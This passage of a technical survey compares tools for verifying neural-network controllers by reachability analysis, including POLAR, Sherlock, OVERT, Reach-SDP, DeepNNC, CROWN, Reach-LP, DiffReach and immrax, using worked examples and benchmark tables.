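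Each neuron in a layer depends only on the previous layer's outputs, so Verisig 2.0 can analyse the neurons on separate processor cores. The table compares its running times with those of the earlier Verisig, which also propagates Taylor models but uses neither technique inside the network.

| Problem | Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Earlier Verisig | Verisig 2.0, 1 core | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores |
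|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 × 16 | 33 s | 52 s | 48 s |
| Mountain Car | 2 × 200 | not verified | 4,311 s | 1,241 s |
| B5, sigmoid | 3 × 100 | 1,063 s | 196 s | 51 s |
| Cruise control | 3 × 20 | not verified | 1,512 s | 529 s |
| Quadrotor, 6 state variables | 2 × 20 | 703 s | 697 s | 636 s |
| Racing car | 2 × 64 | 52,021 s | 3,654 s | 3,411 s |

The cruise control task was to reach a narrow goal set, which requires much tighter enclosures than the safe-distance property that the earlier version proved. Extra cores help most with wide networks and make little difference for the quadrotor and the racing car, probably because the plant takes up most of the running time. Verisig 2.0 failed on one of the 17 test cases, the small system B2 with a tanh controller. On Mountain Car, the remainder grew much faster with larger networks. Ivanov and colleagues caution that this growth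 also depends on the size and shape of the true reachable sets, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of network size.

### Choosing between Taylor and Bernstein polynomials

A Taylor expansion requires derivatives, and ReLU has none at zero, so POLAR can also use Bernstein polynomials. It bounds their error by sampling, as ReachNN does. With m samples on the input interval [l, r], it adds L(r − l)/m to the largest difference it measures between the polynomial and the activation function, where L is a Lipschitz constant of the activation function. The gap in ReachNN's proof doesn't affect this bound, because an activation function has only one input.

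For smooth functions on narrow ranges, this bound is much looser than the one from Taylor's theorem. On the range of width 0.183 from the sigmoid example, 100 samples add 0.25·0.183/100, or about 0.00046, nearly thirty times the entire Taylor error. On wide ranges, Bernstein polynomials can have the advantage because they converge to any continuous function on any bounded range, while Taylor polynomials of the sigmoid stop converging beyond a certain width.

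POLAR does not simply choose the polynomial with the smaller error, because substitution can reverse the order. Huang and colleagues show this with two approximations of the sigmoid:

p₁ = 0.5 + 0.25x − 0.02083x³, with error in [−0.00008, 0.00019],
p₂ = 0.5 + 0.24855x − 0.004583x³, with error in [−0.00024, 0.00024].

The neuron's input is the Taylor model x = 0.1y − 0.1y² + [−0.1, 0.1], with y in [−1, 1]. Although p₁ is more accurate than p₂, substituting the input into p₁ gives a reported remainder of [−0.0466, 0.0477], compared with only [−0.0253, 0.0253] for p₂.

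The incoming remainder of ±0.1 is hundreds of times larger than the error of either approximation. What matters is how strongly each polynomial multiplies it:

| Contribution to the remainder | p₁ | p₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear term times ±0.1 | ±0.0250 | ±0.0249 |
| Cubic term, including dropped powers of y | about ±0.0005 | about ±0.0001 |
| Error of the approximation | up to 0.0002 | up to 0.0002 |
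| Total | about ±0.0256 | about ±0.0252 |

After substitution, p₂ does have the smaller remainder, because its coefficients are smaller. But the printed coefficients give a difference of about 2% and don't reproduce the published remainder of about ±0.047 for p₁. The example still shows that accuracy before substitution doesn't guarantee accuracy afterwards. POLAR therefore computes both versions for each neuron, carries out both substitutions, and keeps the one with the smaller remainder.

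### A tighter rule for ReLU

For ReLU, the tool can find the exact error of a Bernstein polynomial without sampling. If the neuron's input range contains both signs, POLAR-Express computes the Bernstein polynomial p, shifts it down by half its value at zero, and uses the same amount as the remainder:

ReLU(z) ∈ p(z) − p(0)/2 + [−p(0)/2, p(0)/2].

This rule is sound because ReLU is convex, meaning its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points.

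- The polynomial never falls below ReLU. Its value at z is a weighted average of ReLU at points whose own weighted average is z. For a convex function, the average of the values is at least the value at the average point.
- The gap between them is largest at zero. The Bernstein polynomial of a convex function is itself convex, so its slope never decreases. For ReLU, the slope is at least 0 at l and at most 1 at r. To the left of zero, ReLU is 0 and the gap equals p, which never falls as z increases. To the right, the gap is p(z) − z, which never rises.

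The gap therefore lies between 0 and p(0), and shifting the polynomial down by p(0)/2 centres the error at zero. The remainder cannot be smaller for this polynomial, because the gap is 0 at both ends of the input range and p(0) when the input is zero.

On [−1, 1], the degree-2 polynomial is 0.25(z + 1)², so p(0) = 0.25 and the remainder is ±0.125. The sampling rule with 100 samples gives about ±0.265, more than twice as large. Huang and colleagues first used the new rule in POLAR's entry for the 2022 competition. Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with the original POLAR on B5 with a ReLU controller, using the same settings for both. POLAR-Express produced tighter flowpipes and took 1.8 s instead of 7.1 s.

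The rule generalises two enclosures used with zonotopes. Degree 1 gives the parallelogram of ordinary zonotopes, and degree 2 on [−1, 1] gives the same parabola as CORA's closed formula. On lopsided ranges, the Bernstein polynomial is less likely to give a loose enclosure. For l = −1 and r = 9, its degree-2 enclosure has height 0.81, compared with 0.9 for the parallelogram and 1.87 for CORA's formula.

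Raising the degree never increases the enclosure's height, but the height decreases slowly because a polynomial cannot approximate a sharp bend closely. On [−1, 1], the height is 0.5 at degree 1, 0.25 at degrees 2 and 3, 0.19 at degree 4, and still about 0.1 at degree 16.

In the halving loop, the degree-2 rule encloses the next state in 0.5x₀ + [−0.125, 0.125], which has the same range as CORA's polynomial zonotope. After that, the remainder grows as in the shrink wrapping example, and the two neurons add new errors each period. With Taylor model arithmetic alone, the enclosure shrinks to about ±0.57 at step 2, then widens and exceeds ±1 at step 4. Shrink wrapping after every step would give ±0.39 at step 2 and ±0.15 at step 4, where the true set is ±0.0625.

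### Symbolic remainders

Within the network, POLAR slows the growth of remainders by postponing their evaluation. Let Q_i be the diagonal matrix of the linear coefficients in the activation polynomials of layer i. If the network's input has the remainder I₁, the first layer's output is

q₁(x₀) + J₁ + Q₁W₁I₁.

Here q₁ is the polynomial part, and J₁ collects the layer's approximation errors, the dropped terms, and the effect of I₁ on the nonlinear terms. The second layer multiplies both remainder terms by Q₂W₂ and adds its own errors J₂:

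q₂(x₀) + J₂ + Q₂W₂J₁ + Q₂W₂Q₁W₁I₁.

Standard Taylor model arithmetic encloses Q₁W₁I₁ in a box after the first layer, multiplies this box by Q₂W₂, and encloses the result in another box. POLAR instead stores I₁ and J₁ with their matrices, multiplies the matrices first, and computes a box for the final remainder only after the last layer. *Case Study* (2024), which applies POLAR-Express to safety verification at run time, describes this as avoiding the wrapping effect in linear mappings.

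Suppose that Q₁W₁ and Q₂W₂ each rotate the plane by 45° and that I₁ is the box ±0.1 in both coordinates. Standard arithmetic enlarges this box to ±0.14 after the first layer and ±0.2 after the second. The product of the two matrices is a 90° rotation, which maps the box onto itself, so the symbolic method returns ±0.1.

The tool cannot use the stored matrices for the nonlinear terms of the activation polynomials. To bound these terms, it evaluates the remainder as a box in every layer, but it does not pass this box on as the linear part of the remainder.

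At layer i, the tool must multiply i − 1 stored matrices by Q_iW_i and add up the results. The number of matrix products therefore grows with the square of the depth, from 45 for ten layers to 190 for twenty, while the work of standard arithmetic grows linearly. The width of the widest layer bounds the size of the matrices. The extra work matters little for the competition's controllers, which have at most five hidden layers.

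Symbolic remainders do not prevent the growth in the halving loop, because POLAR converts the remainder to an interval before passing the control input to the plant solver. The error in that loop arises after the network analysis, when the plant step combines the remainders of x and u.

### What each technique contributes

Huang and colleagues tested both techniques separately on a quadrotor with twelve state variables, whose controller had three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons each. Each coordinate of the initial position and velocity could vary by the stated half-width. The table gives the running time and the width of the altitude's remainder after 50 control periods.

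| Half-width, degree | Taylor only | Choice of Taylor or Bernstein | Taylor with symbolic remainders | Both techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, degree 2 | failed | 0.010, 325 s | 0.0023, 319 s | 0.0011, 289 s |
| 0.1, degree 3 | 0.0018, 352 s | 0.0017, 349 s | 0.00022, 287 s | 0.00022, 287 s |
| 0.2, degree 4 | 0.0050, 761 s | 0.0047, 728 s | 0.00092, 403 s | 0.00081, 396 s |
| 0.4, degree 4 | failed | failed | failed | 0.037, 1,271 s |

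Symbolic remainders account for most of the improvement. They require extra matrix products but still save time on the harder settings. The developers attribute this to the smaller sets that the rest of the analysis handles. The choice of polynomial matters less often. Each run analyses 9,600 neurons (192 in each of 50 periods), and POLAR chose a Bernstein polynomial for fewer than 10% of them in every test. With symbolic remainders and a half-width of 0.1 or less, it chose none at degrees 3 and 4. For the widest initial set, however, the analysis succeeded only with both techniques, even though POLAR chose Bernstein polynomials for just 3.25% of the neurons.

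POLAR-Express also analyses the neurons of a layer in parallel. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on the same quadrotor problem, using a six-core computer.

| Part of the analysis | 1 thread | 12 threads |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 809.4 s | 316.8 s |
| Plant | 197.6 s | 212.5 s |
| Total | 1,007.0 s | 529.3 s |

The network analysis became 2.6 times as fast, but the whole run became only 1.9 times as fast because the plant analysis did not speed up. On small problems, managing the threads can take longer than the analysis itself. For one ReLU controller with two layers of 20 neurons, the network analysis slowed from 0.09 to 0.54 s.

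### Many variables and wide sets

Huang and colleagues tested POLAR on the quadrotor with networks of two to five hidden layers and 64 to 200 neurons per layer, and found that it scaled well in both depth and width. The main difficulty is the size of the polynomials, because every neuron needs one in the initial state variables. A polynomial of degree 4 in twelve variables can have 1,820 terms. The quadrotor has twelve state variables, but only six vary initially, so the problem is easier and a polynomial of degree 4 has at most 210 terms.

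Lowering the degree shortens the polynomials but moves more of the function into the remainder. For an initial set of half-width 0.2, POLAR completed the quadrotor analysis with degree 3 or 4 but failed with degree 2, even with both techniques. At degree 4, increasing the initial set's half-width from 0.05 to 0.4 made the final remainder about 600 times as wide and raised the running time from 270 to 1,271 s. Wang and colleagues also list long control periods and a large number of periods as obstacles, because both make it harder to carry dependencies through the plant.

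Large remainders can grow very quickly. When Huang and colleagues ran Verisig 2.0 on the quadrotor, the remainders of the control inputs reached 10¹⁵ in the fourth control period. At that point the polynomial provides no useful information, so the method is no better than interval arithmetic.

The same problem arises with controllers that compute their input by optimisation instead of a neural network. In *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026) analyse controllers that take a fixed number of gradient descent steps at every reading. Each step acts much like a network layer, but its formula can be far more complicated. For a cart and pole, one component of the gradient is a fraction with 31,158 terms in the numerator and 486 in the denominator. With eight gradient steps per reading and 50 readings, the analysis must pass through 400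 such updates. To limit the remainders, they apply shrink wrapping separately to the plant's state and the planned control inputs, replacing one large problem with two smaller ones. They also propagate the remainders of the planned inputs symbolically.

Shen and Chou avoid long polynomials by restricting the Taylor models in DiffReach to linear terms, with an optional set of terms that combine a state variable with time. They tested the tool on systems with up to 72 dimensions. At 72 dimensions, a general polynomial of degree 3 would have 67,525 terms. However, they found linear Taylor models too loose for the network, because each layer's approximation is chosen without regard to the layers after it. They therefore handle the network with CROWN, which computes linear bounds by working backward from the output.

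## Bounding the controller's output by optimisation

Taylor model methods propagate a description of the state through the network and read off the range of the control input. A tool can also find the bounds of that range directly by optimisation. For a chosen direction c, it maximises and minimises c·N(x) over the states x in the current set X̂_k. Using one direction per control input gives a box. Further directions cut the box down to a polytope, because each maximum d adds the inequality c·u ≤ d.

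Finding a network's maximum output is difficult because the output can have many local maxima. Exact methods encode the network for a solver that always finds the global maximum. Relaxations solve an easier problem whose maximum is at least as high as the network's.

### The mixed-integer encoding

Suppose that a ReLU neuron's input z lies in [l, r], with l < 0 < r. Four linear inequalities and a variable t, which must be 0 or 1, describe its output y exactly:

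y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ rt, y ≤ z − l(1 − t).

If t = 1, then y ≥ z and y ≤ z give y = z, and y ≥ 0 requires z ≥ 0. If t = 0, then y = 0, and y ≥ z requires z ≤ 0.

Together with the weights and a description of X̂_k, these inequalities form a mixed-integer linear program. Solvers first let each t take any value between 0 and 1, which gives the triangle relaxation used with star sets. They then fix t for one neuron after another until the bound is exact. In the worst case they must try every combination of values.

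### Sherlock's range search

Sherlock, which later fitted polynomials to controllers, began as a tool for computing output ranges. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid solving the full program at once. To find the maximum u of an output to within a tolerance δ, Sherlock alternates between a cheap local search and an expensive global one:

1. Pick a state in the set and run the network on it.
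2. Find the neurons that are active at this state. All states that activate the same neurons form a polyhedron on which the network is linear, so a linear program finds the highest output there. Repeat from the new state until the output stops rising, and call the result u.
3. Use the mixed-integer encoding to check whether any state in the whole set gives an output of at least u + δ.
4. If one exists, return to step 2 from that state. Otherwise, report u + δ as the upper bound.

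The reported bound is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most δ. The search must end because each round raises u by at least δ. The mixed-integer solver only has to find a better state, not the best one, and the linear programs produce most of the increase in u.

In the halving loop with δ = 0.1, the search might start at x = 0.5, where u = −0.5. Only the second neuron is active for x between 0 and 1, so the linear program moves to x = 0 and raises the output to 0. If the local search stops there, the global search finds a better state, such as x = −0.3. The next linear program reaches x = −1 and the output 1. No state gives 1.1, so Sherlock reports 1.1 as the upper bound.

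Dutta and colleagues report consistent performance on random networks of up to 100 neurons, or 250 if most of the weights are zero. They also analysed trained networks of up to 1,500 neurons. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that Sherlock handles one output at a time.

### Including the plant

Sherlock's range for u in the halving loop is almost exact, but even the exact range only bounds the next state to [−1.5, 1.5]. For a tighter bound, the optimisation has to include the plant or return bounds on u that depend on x.

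A linear plant is easy to include in the program because the next state Ax + By is linear in variables that the program already contains. The solver can therefore maximise the next state instead of the control input. In the halving loop, it maximises x + 0.5(y₁ − y₂), where y₁ = ReLU(−x) and y₂ = ReLU(x), and returns 0.5.

OVERT extends this to nonlinear plants in discrete time. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, first break the plant's equation into simple steps by naming the intermediate results. For example, sin(x² + y − log z) becomes

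v₁ = x², v₂ = log z, v₃ = v₁ + y − v₂, v₄ = sin v₃.

OVERT shifts both variables in a product to positive ranges, then rewrites the product as xy = exp(log x + log y). Every nonlinear function then has a single input, so one piecewise-linear function above it and another below are enough to enclose it.

Where a function is convex, chords bound it from above and tangents from below. OVERT chooses the break points that minimise the area between each bound and the function. For chords, the function's slope at each interior break point must equal the slope of the line joining its two neighbours. For x² on [0, 1], this spaces the break points evenly, and n chords leave a gap of at most 1/(4n²), which is 0.0625 for two chords and 0.0025 for ten. A numerical error in placing the points loosens the enclosure slightly, but the chords still lie above the function. OVERT also moves both bounds outward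 by a small margin to cover rounding.

Maxima and minima of linear functions can express these broken lines, so the mixed-integer encoding covers the plant as well as the network. Sidrane and colleagues then compute reachable sets in three ways:

- The concrete method solves one step at a time and stores each result as a box. It is very fast, but the errors compound.
- The symbolic method keeps the constraints of all steps in one program and computes a box only at the end. The sets are much tighter, but each step adds about as many constraints as the first, which limits the horizon.
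- The hybrid method solves several steps together, stores a box, and starts again from there. With the setting [5, 10, 5], it does so at steps 5, 15 and 20.

For the square that turns by 45° at each step, the concrete method would give a box 1.6 wide after eight steps, while the symbolic method would give the true width of 0.1. The symbolic method still needs the one-step boxes, because each broken line is valid only over a known interval.

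To check safety, OVERT can also add the unsafe condition to the constraints and have the solver search for a run that satisfies them all. This avoids the error of enclosing the set in a box, though the solver may find a run that exists only in the enclosure. The proofs cover only discrete-time plants, such as the pendulum that Sidrane and colleagues discretise with Euler steps.

### Semidefinite relaxation

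Reach-SDP replaces the binary variables with quadratic conditions. The output of a ReLU neuron satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y(y − z) = 0,

and the product is zero only if y = 0 or y = z. To prove an upper bound, the solver looks for a way to write the gap between the bound and the next state as a sum of squares and other terms that the conditions make nonnegative. For the halving loop, whose first neuron satisfies y₁(y₁ + x) = 0, one such proof is

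0.5 − x_{k+1} = 0.5(y₂ − x) + 0.25(1 − x − y₁)² + 0.25(1 − x²) + 0.25y₁².

No term on the right is negative for x in [−1, 1], so the next state is at most 0.5.

Finding the weights in such a proof requires solving a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknowns form a matrix that must not have negative eigenvalues. The matrix grows with the number of neurons, which makes the method slow. For larger networks, even the tightest bound that a proof of this form can establish may be above the true maximum. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, add that Reach-SDP works only with linear plants.

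### Lipschitz search over the whole loop

Zhang and colleagues' own tool, DeepNNC, does not use the equations of the network or the plant. It treats each state variable at a given time as a function φ of the initial state and evaluates φ by simulating the loop. If L is a Lipschitz constant of φ, two simulated values limit how low φ can fall between them. On an interval [a, b] the lower bound is

R = (φ(a) + φ(b))/2 − L(b − a)/2.

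DeepNNC takes the interval with the lowest R, runs a new simulation from the point where φ could fall that low, and splits the interval there. It stops when the lowest R is within a tolerance of the lowest simulated value. After one step of the halving loop, φ(x) = 0.5x. With L = 0.6, simulations from the two ends of [−1, 1] give R = −0.6, and one more from x = −0.83 raises the bound to −0.508. The true minimum is −0.5. DeepNNC computes every bound directly over the initial states, so errors do not accumulate from period to period.

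The guarantee depends on L. Zhang and colleagues prove that a Lipschitz constant exists and derive a factor for each control period of length δ:

(L_u·L_N·δ + 1)·e^(L_x·δ).

L_x and L_u bound how strongly the plant's equation responds to the state and the input, and L_N is the network's Lipschitz constant. For the halving loop, with plant x′ = u sampled every 0.5 s, the computed factor is 1.5, whereas the true factor is 0.5. Over ten periods the computed factor compounds to 57.7, the same as with separate ranges for x and u.

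DeepNNC therefore estimates L as the steepest slope between neighbouring samples, multiplied by a safety factor above 1. This estimate can be too low. For example, x² − 1 equals 0 at both ends of [−1, 1], so the first two samples give a slope of 0, and the search could stop with a minimum of 0 instead of −1. A lower limit on L would prevent this case, but the samples could still miss a narrow dip. The published soundness proof assumes that the estimates are true upper bounds. Without that assumption, DeepNNC's sets are not sound in the sense used for the other tools.

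The table gives the area of the computed set at one chosen time, with the running time in brackets, for four sigmoid controllers. The last column gives the area of the convex hull of 1,000 simulated states, which is a lower bound on the area of the true set's convex hull. B1, like B2 and B5, is a small test system.

| Problem | DeepNNC | Verisig 2.0 | ReachNN* | Simulated states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
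| B1 | 7.8 (0.45 s) | 21 (47 s) | 145 (75 s) | 0.30 |
| B2 | 12 (0.50 s) | 52 (7 s) | 114 (13 s) | 5.7 |
| B5 | 3.5 (0.70 s) | 3.7 (190 s) | 98 (27 s) | 1.7 |
| TORA | 6.2 (3.62 s) | 6.5 (83 s) | 142 (13,350 s) | 3.5 |

DeepNNC's areas are about twice as large as those from simulation in most tests and 26 times as large for B1, though Zhang and colleagues call them slightly larger. The researchers report average speedups of 56 times over Verisig 2.0 and 768 times over ReachNN*. The ReachNN* times for TORA are identical to those POLAR's developers published in 2021, so they were probably measured on a different computer.

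The search also scales poorly with the number of uncertain variables. DeepNNC handles several variables by nesting searches, so each evaluation for the first variable requires a complete search over the others. At 20 evaluations per variable, four variables require 160,000 simulations and six require 64 million. For the airplane problem, which has six uncertain variables, Zhang and colleagues reduced each initial range from [0, 1] to [0.9, 1] and found that the controller violates the specification.

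### Linear bounds from CROWN

CROWN doesn't need a solver. It replaces each neuron with two straight lines and works backward from the quantity to be bounded. For an unstable ReLU neuron, the lines are

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ r(z − l)/(r − l),

where the lower slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. To compute an upper bound, CROWN proceeds as follows:

1. Write the quantity as a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs.
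2. Replace each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line.
3. Insert that layer's weights and biases, which gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Repeat until only x remains.

The result is a linear function of x that lies above the quantity everywhere in the set. CROWN finds the input range [l, r] of each neuron the same way, with that neuron's input as the quantity to bound. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

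The plant can be part of the same computation if each of its operations has linear bounds too. For a product xy with x in [l_x, r_x] and y in [l_y, r_y], expanding (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives the lower bound

xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y,

and similar products give upper bounds. The verifier also has rules for division, powers, exponentials and trigonometric functions.

In the halving loop, the quantity is x + 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x). The first neuron has a positive weight, so CROWN uses its upper line, (1 − x)/2. The second has a negative weight, so CROWN uses its lower line, αx:

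x_{k+1} ≤ x + 0.25(1 − x) − 0.5αx = (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25.

The state affects the result directly and through both neurons, and the backward pass adds up the three coefficients before taking a range. The maximum is at x = 1 for every α:

| Lower slope α | Upper bound on the next state |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

By symmetry, the lower bound is the negative of the upper bound. At α = 0.5, each neuron's two lines are parallel, which gives the range of the ordinary zonotope. At α = 1, the enclosure is exact and stays exact at every later step. All these bounds are valid, so a tool can search for the best α by following the gradient of the bound, as α-CROWN does.

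The search must use the next state as its objective. CROWN bounds the control input by u ≤ 0.5 − (0.5 + α)x, whose maximum over [−1, 1] is 1 + α. Minimising this maximum gives α = 0 and the exact range of u, but inserting the resulting bound into the plant step gives [−1, 1] for the next state, the worst result in the table.

### Reach-LP

Reach-LP applies CROWN to controllers of linear plants. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, substitutes CROWN's linear bounds on u into the plant equation, choosing the upper or lower bound according to the sign of u's coefficient. This gives a linear function a·x + b that bounds one coordinate of the next state. If the current set is a polytope, a linear program finds the function's maximum over it. For a box with centre m and half-widths e, the maximum is a·m + |a|·e + b.

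Everett tested six methods on a double integrator controlled by a neural network with two hidden layers of five ReLU neurons. The error is the excess area of the computed box relative to the smallest box around simulated states.

| Method | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN for the network, then the plant | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
| Interval bounds with splitting, then the plant | 0.888 s | 70,218 |
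| Reach-LP | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, initial set in 16 pieces | 0.263 s | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | 42.57 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, initial set in 16 pieces | 670.26 s | 12 |

The methods in the first and third rows both use CROWN and take about the same time, but using the bounds as functions of the state reduces the error about 400-fold. Reach-SDP is about eight times as accurate as Reach-LP but 2,500 times slower. Reach-LP with the initial set split into 16 pieces is both faster and more accurate here than Reach-SDP without splitting. The exact figures depend on the set-up. For example, Zhang and Xu, who compared the same methods with constrained zonotopes, measured an error of 330 for Reach-LP.

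### Bounding one step or many

Reach-LP encloses the state in a new box or polytope after each step, so wrapping still occurs. CROWN can also treat several steps as one long computation and trace the bounds back to the initial set. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) calls this one-shot reachability if it covers the whole horizon. For the rotating square, the backward pass multiplies the rotation matrices before computing a range, so the result is exact after every full turn. One-shot bounding gives no improvement in the halving loop.

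The drawback of a one-shot analysis is its longer backward passes. If every neuron's input range needs its own pass, one-step and one-shot analyses need the same number of passes, but in the one-shot analysis a pass that starts at step k runs through all k steps. Over fifty steps, the average pass is about 25 times as long as in the one-step analysis.

Nath and colleagues use one-shot bounding to verify robots that follow plans from large generative models. These models have millions of parameters, too many to analyse, so the analysis covers only the small network, of at most 100 neurons, that keeps the robot on one fixed plan. Nath and colleagues treat the disturbance at each step as an additional input to the computation. They apply the method to plans hundreds of steps long and to a quadcopter model with 12 state variables.

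Unrolling also allows more flexible shapes. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) bounds each reachable set by a polytope whose face directions follow the network's weights. If a linear layer W acts on a set with face directions C, the new directions are CW†, where W† is the pseudo-inverse of W. If W is a rotation, the directions rotate with the set. The method then maximises the set's extent along each direction over the initial box, using DeepPoly's linear bounds and splitting the box where these are too loose.

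To use standard verifiers, Entesari and Fazlyab turn a linear plant and its controller into a single ReLU network. They carry the state past the controller's layers with the identity x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). This rewriting is exact, but the verifier must also compute linear bounds for the added neurons. DeepPoly allows only slopes of 0 and 1 for the lower bounds, and in the rewritten halving loop its best upper bound is 1 instead of 0.5. Splitting the initial set at 0 fixes the sign of every neuron's input and removes this error.

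### CROWN-Reach

CROWN alone doesn't enclose a continuous plant's motion between readings, so CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines it with Taylor model flowpipes from Flow*. Sasaki and colleagues, who include the tool's developers, say it also splits the initial set and searches for counterexamples by simulation.

At each control step, CROWN-Reach uses CROWN or α-CROWN to compute linear bounds on the control input as functions of the state. It then combines these bounds symbolically with the Taylor models of the state, which preserves the input's dependence on the state.

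Shen and Chou instead say that CROWN-Reach and similar tools convert Taylor models to intervals before applying CROWN, which discards linear dependencies. Both descriptions could be partly right. Standard CROWN needs a box of states to choose its lines, but a tool can still insert the Taylor model into the resulting linear functions.

In the 2026 competition, CROWN-Reach verified the cruise controller in 2.9 s and the unicycle in 10.5 s. Several harder problems required splitting the initial set into equal pieces, which the tool analyses in parallel:

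| Problem | Pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU controller | 12 | 2.9 s |
| Navigation, controller trained for robustness | 25 | 22 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 225 | 67 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | 640 | 135 s |
| Quadrotor | 1,024 | 3,466 s |

CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" for CartPole. For an aircraft collision avoidance problem with nine possible advisories, it used the network bounds to prove at each step that only one advisory was possible, so the analysis did not have to branch.

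Graphics processors can run CROWN's matrix products quickly, even for very large networks. But Flow* runs on ordinary processor cores, so they do not speed up the plant analysis.

### Running the whole loop on a graphics processor

Shen and Chou's DiffReach runs the plant analysis on the graphics processor too. Its linear Taylor models always have the same number of coefficients, so the processor can handle many sets at once. DiffReach passes such a model, c + Az + I, to CROWN by treating z and the remainder as separate inputs and analysing the network N(c + Az + r), with r in I. It requires CROWN's upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, which rules out some tighter bounds but ensures that the result is again a linear Taylor model in z.

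Shen and Chou compared DiffReach with one-shot CROWN on a discrete-time neural model of a plant, over ten steps and 128 initial sets. CROWN's sets were slightly tighter, but DiffReach was about 100 times faster. Part of this speedup may come from the software rather than the shorter passes.

For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables in total, DiffReach computed 100 steps in 0.20 s, compared with 0.14 s for one quadrotor. The computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs. The bounds were looser for a robot arm with ten joints. The computed horizontal range of its tip was 0.84 wide, compared with 0.48 in simulation, and splitting the initial set into 512 pieces reduced it only to 0.74.

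DiffReach is also differentiable, so it can compute how the size of the reachable set changes with the network's weights. Shen and Chou add the total width of the computed sets to the training loss, which favours controllers with small reachable sets. The resulting networks track their targets only slightly worse than normally trained ones, and their computed sets are much tighter.

Long horizons remain difficult for continuous plants. When Shen and Chou extended the quadrotor runs to five times their original length, 42% of the computed sets became infinitely large. Splitting the initial ranges of the roll, pitch and yaw states cut this to 24%.

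## Interval embeddings for controllers in continuous feedback

DiffReach stores a linear Taylor model for every set. immrax, a tool from the Georgia Institute of Technology that also runs on graphics processors, can instead use plain boxes, which take only two numbers per state variable. It treats the lower and upper corners of the box as the state of a new system with 2n variables. A single trajectory of this embedding system bounds every trajectory of the original n-variable loop. immrax currently assumes that the controller acts continuously, without holding its input between readings.

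### Inclusion functions

An inclusion function for f takes a box and returns lower and upper bounds on f that hold everywhere in it. The natural inclusion function computes these bounds with plain interval arithmetic. A Jacobian-based one evaluates f at a single point and uses interval bounds on the partial derivatives to limit how far f can change from there.

Neither natural inclusion functions nor those expanded from corners of the box are always tighter. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, compare the two with x₁ and x₂ both in [−0.1, 0.1]. For (x₁ + x₂)², the natural function gives the exact range [0, 0.04], while the corner expansion gives [−0.12, 0.16]. For x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, the corner expansion gives the exact range [−0.18, 0.22], while the natural function gives [−0.22, 0.22]. Both methods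 give valid bounds, so a tool can intersect their results for the same function.

Mixed monotonicity provides another kind. The function x₁ − x₂ rises with x₁ and falls with x₂, so its minimum over a box is at the lowest x₁ and highest x₂. A function f is mixed monotone if some function g(x, y) is nondecreasing in x, nonincreasing in y, and satisfies g(x, x) = f(x). On a box with lower corner p and upper corner q, f then lies between g(p, q) and g(q, p). Every continuous function has such a g, but finding a tight one can require optimisation. Bounds from neural network verifiers don't usually have this form, so Jafarpour and colleagues base their embedding on inclusion functions in general.

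### From n states to 2n

A trajectory can leave a box only through one of its faces. The upper bound q_i therefore only has to move at least as fast as the trajectories on the face x_i = q_i, and likewise for p_i:

p_i′ = lower bound on f_i over the face x_i = p_i,
q_i′ = upper bound on f_i over the face x_i = q_i.

With continuous feedback, the halving loop becomes x′ = u = −x. Each face of the box [p, q] is a single point, so the upper bound follows q′ = −q. After 0.5 s, the box [−1, 1] shrinks to [−0.607, 0.607], which is the exact reachable set. If the analysis used the controller's range over the whole box, it would have to allow q′ = −p, and the box would grow to [−1.65, 1.65].

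Jafarpour and colleagues prove that the embedding's trajectory encloses all reachable states under these conditions:

- The plant's equation is locally Lipschitz, and disturbances stay within their assumed intervals.
- The inclusion function is valid for the closed loop on the current box. Bounds on the network hold only for the box they were computed for, so the tool recomputes them at every integration step.

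The proof applies to the exact solution of the embedding system, but the published experiments use standard numerical integration, with no reported error bound. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024) note in *immrax* that the tool doesn't bound rounding errors either. In the halving loop, Euler steps of 0.01 s give a box of ±0.605, slightly smaller than the true ±0.607. A box that is too small can miss reachable states, so a proof with a very small margin is not reliable.

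### A linear example with two states

Jafarpour and colleagues illustrate the role of the controller with a linear feedback rule in place of a network:

x₁′ = −2x₁ + x₂,
x₂′ = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, with u = −3x₁ − 3x₂.

Let the box have half-widths r₁ and r₂ around the origin. The first equation gives r₁′ = −2r₁ + r₂. The growth of r₂ depends on how the analysis bounds u on the face x₂ = r₂:

- The range of u over the whole box reaches 3r₁ + 3r₂, so r₂′ = 4r₁ + r₂.
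- The range of u on the face reaches only 3r₁ − 3r₂, so r₂′ = 4r₁ − 5r₂.
- Substituting u first gives x₂′ = −2x₁ − 5x₂, so r₂′ = 2r₁ − 5r₂.

Starting from r₁ = r₂ = 1, the half-widths after one time unit are:

| Treatment of the controller | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Range over the whole box | 2.99 | 11.8 |
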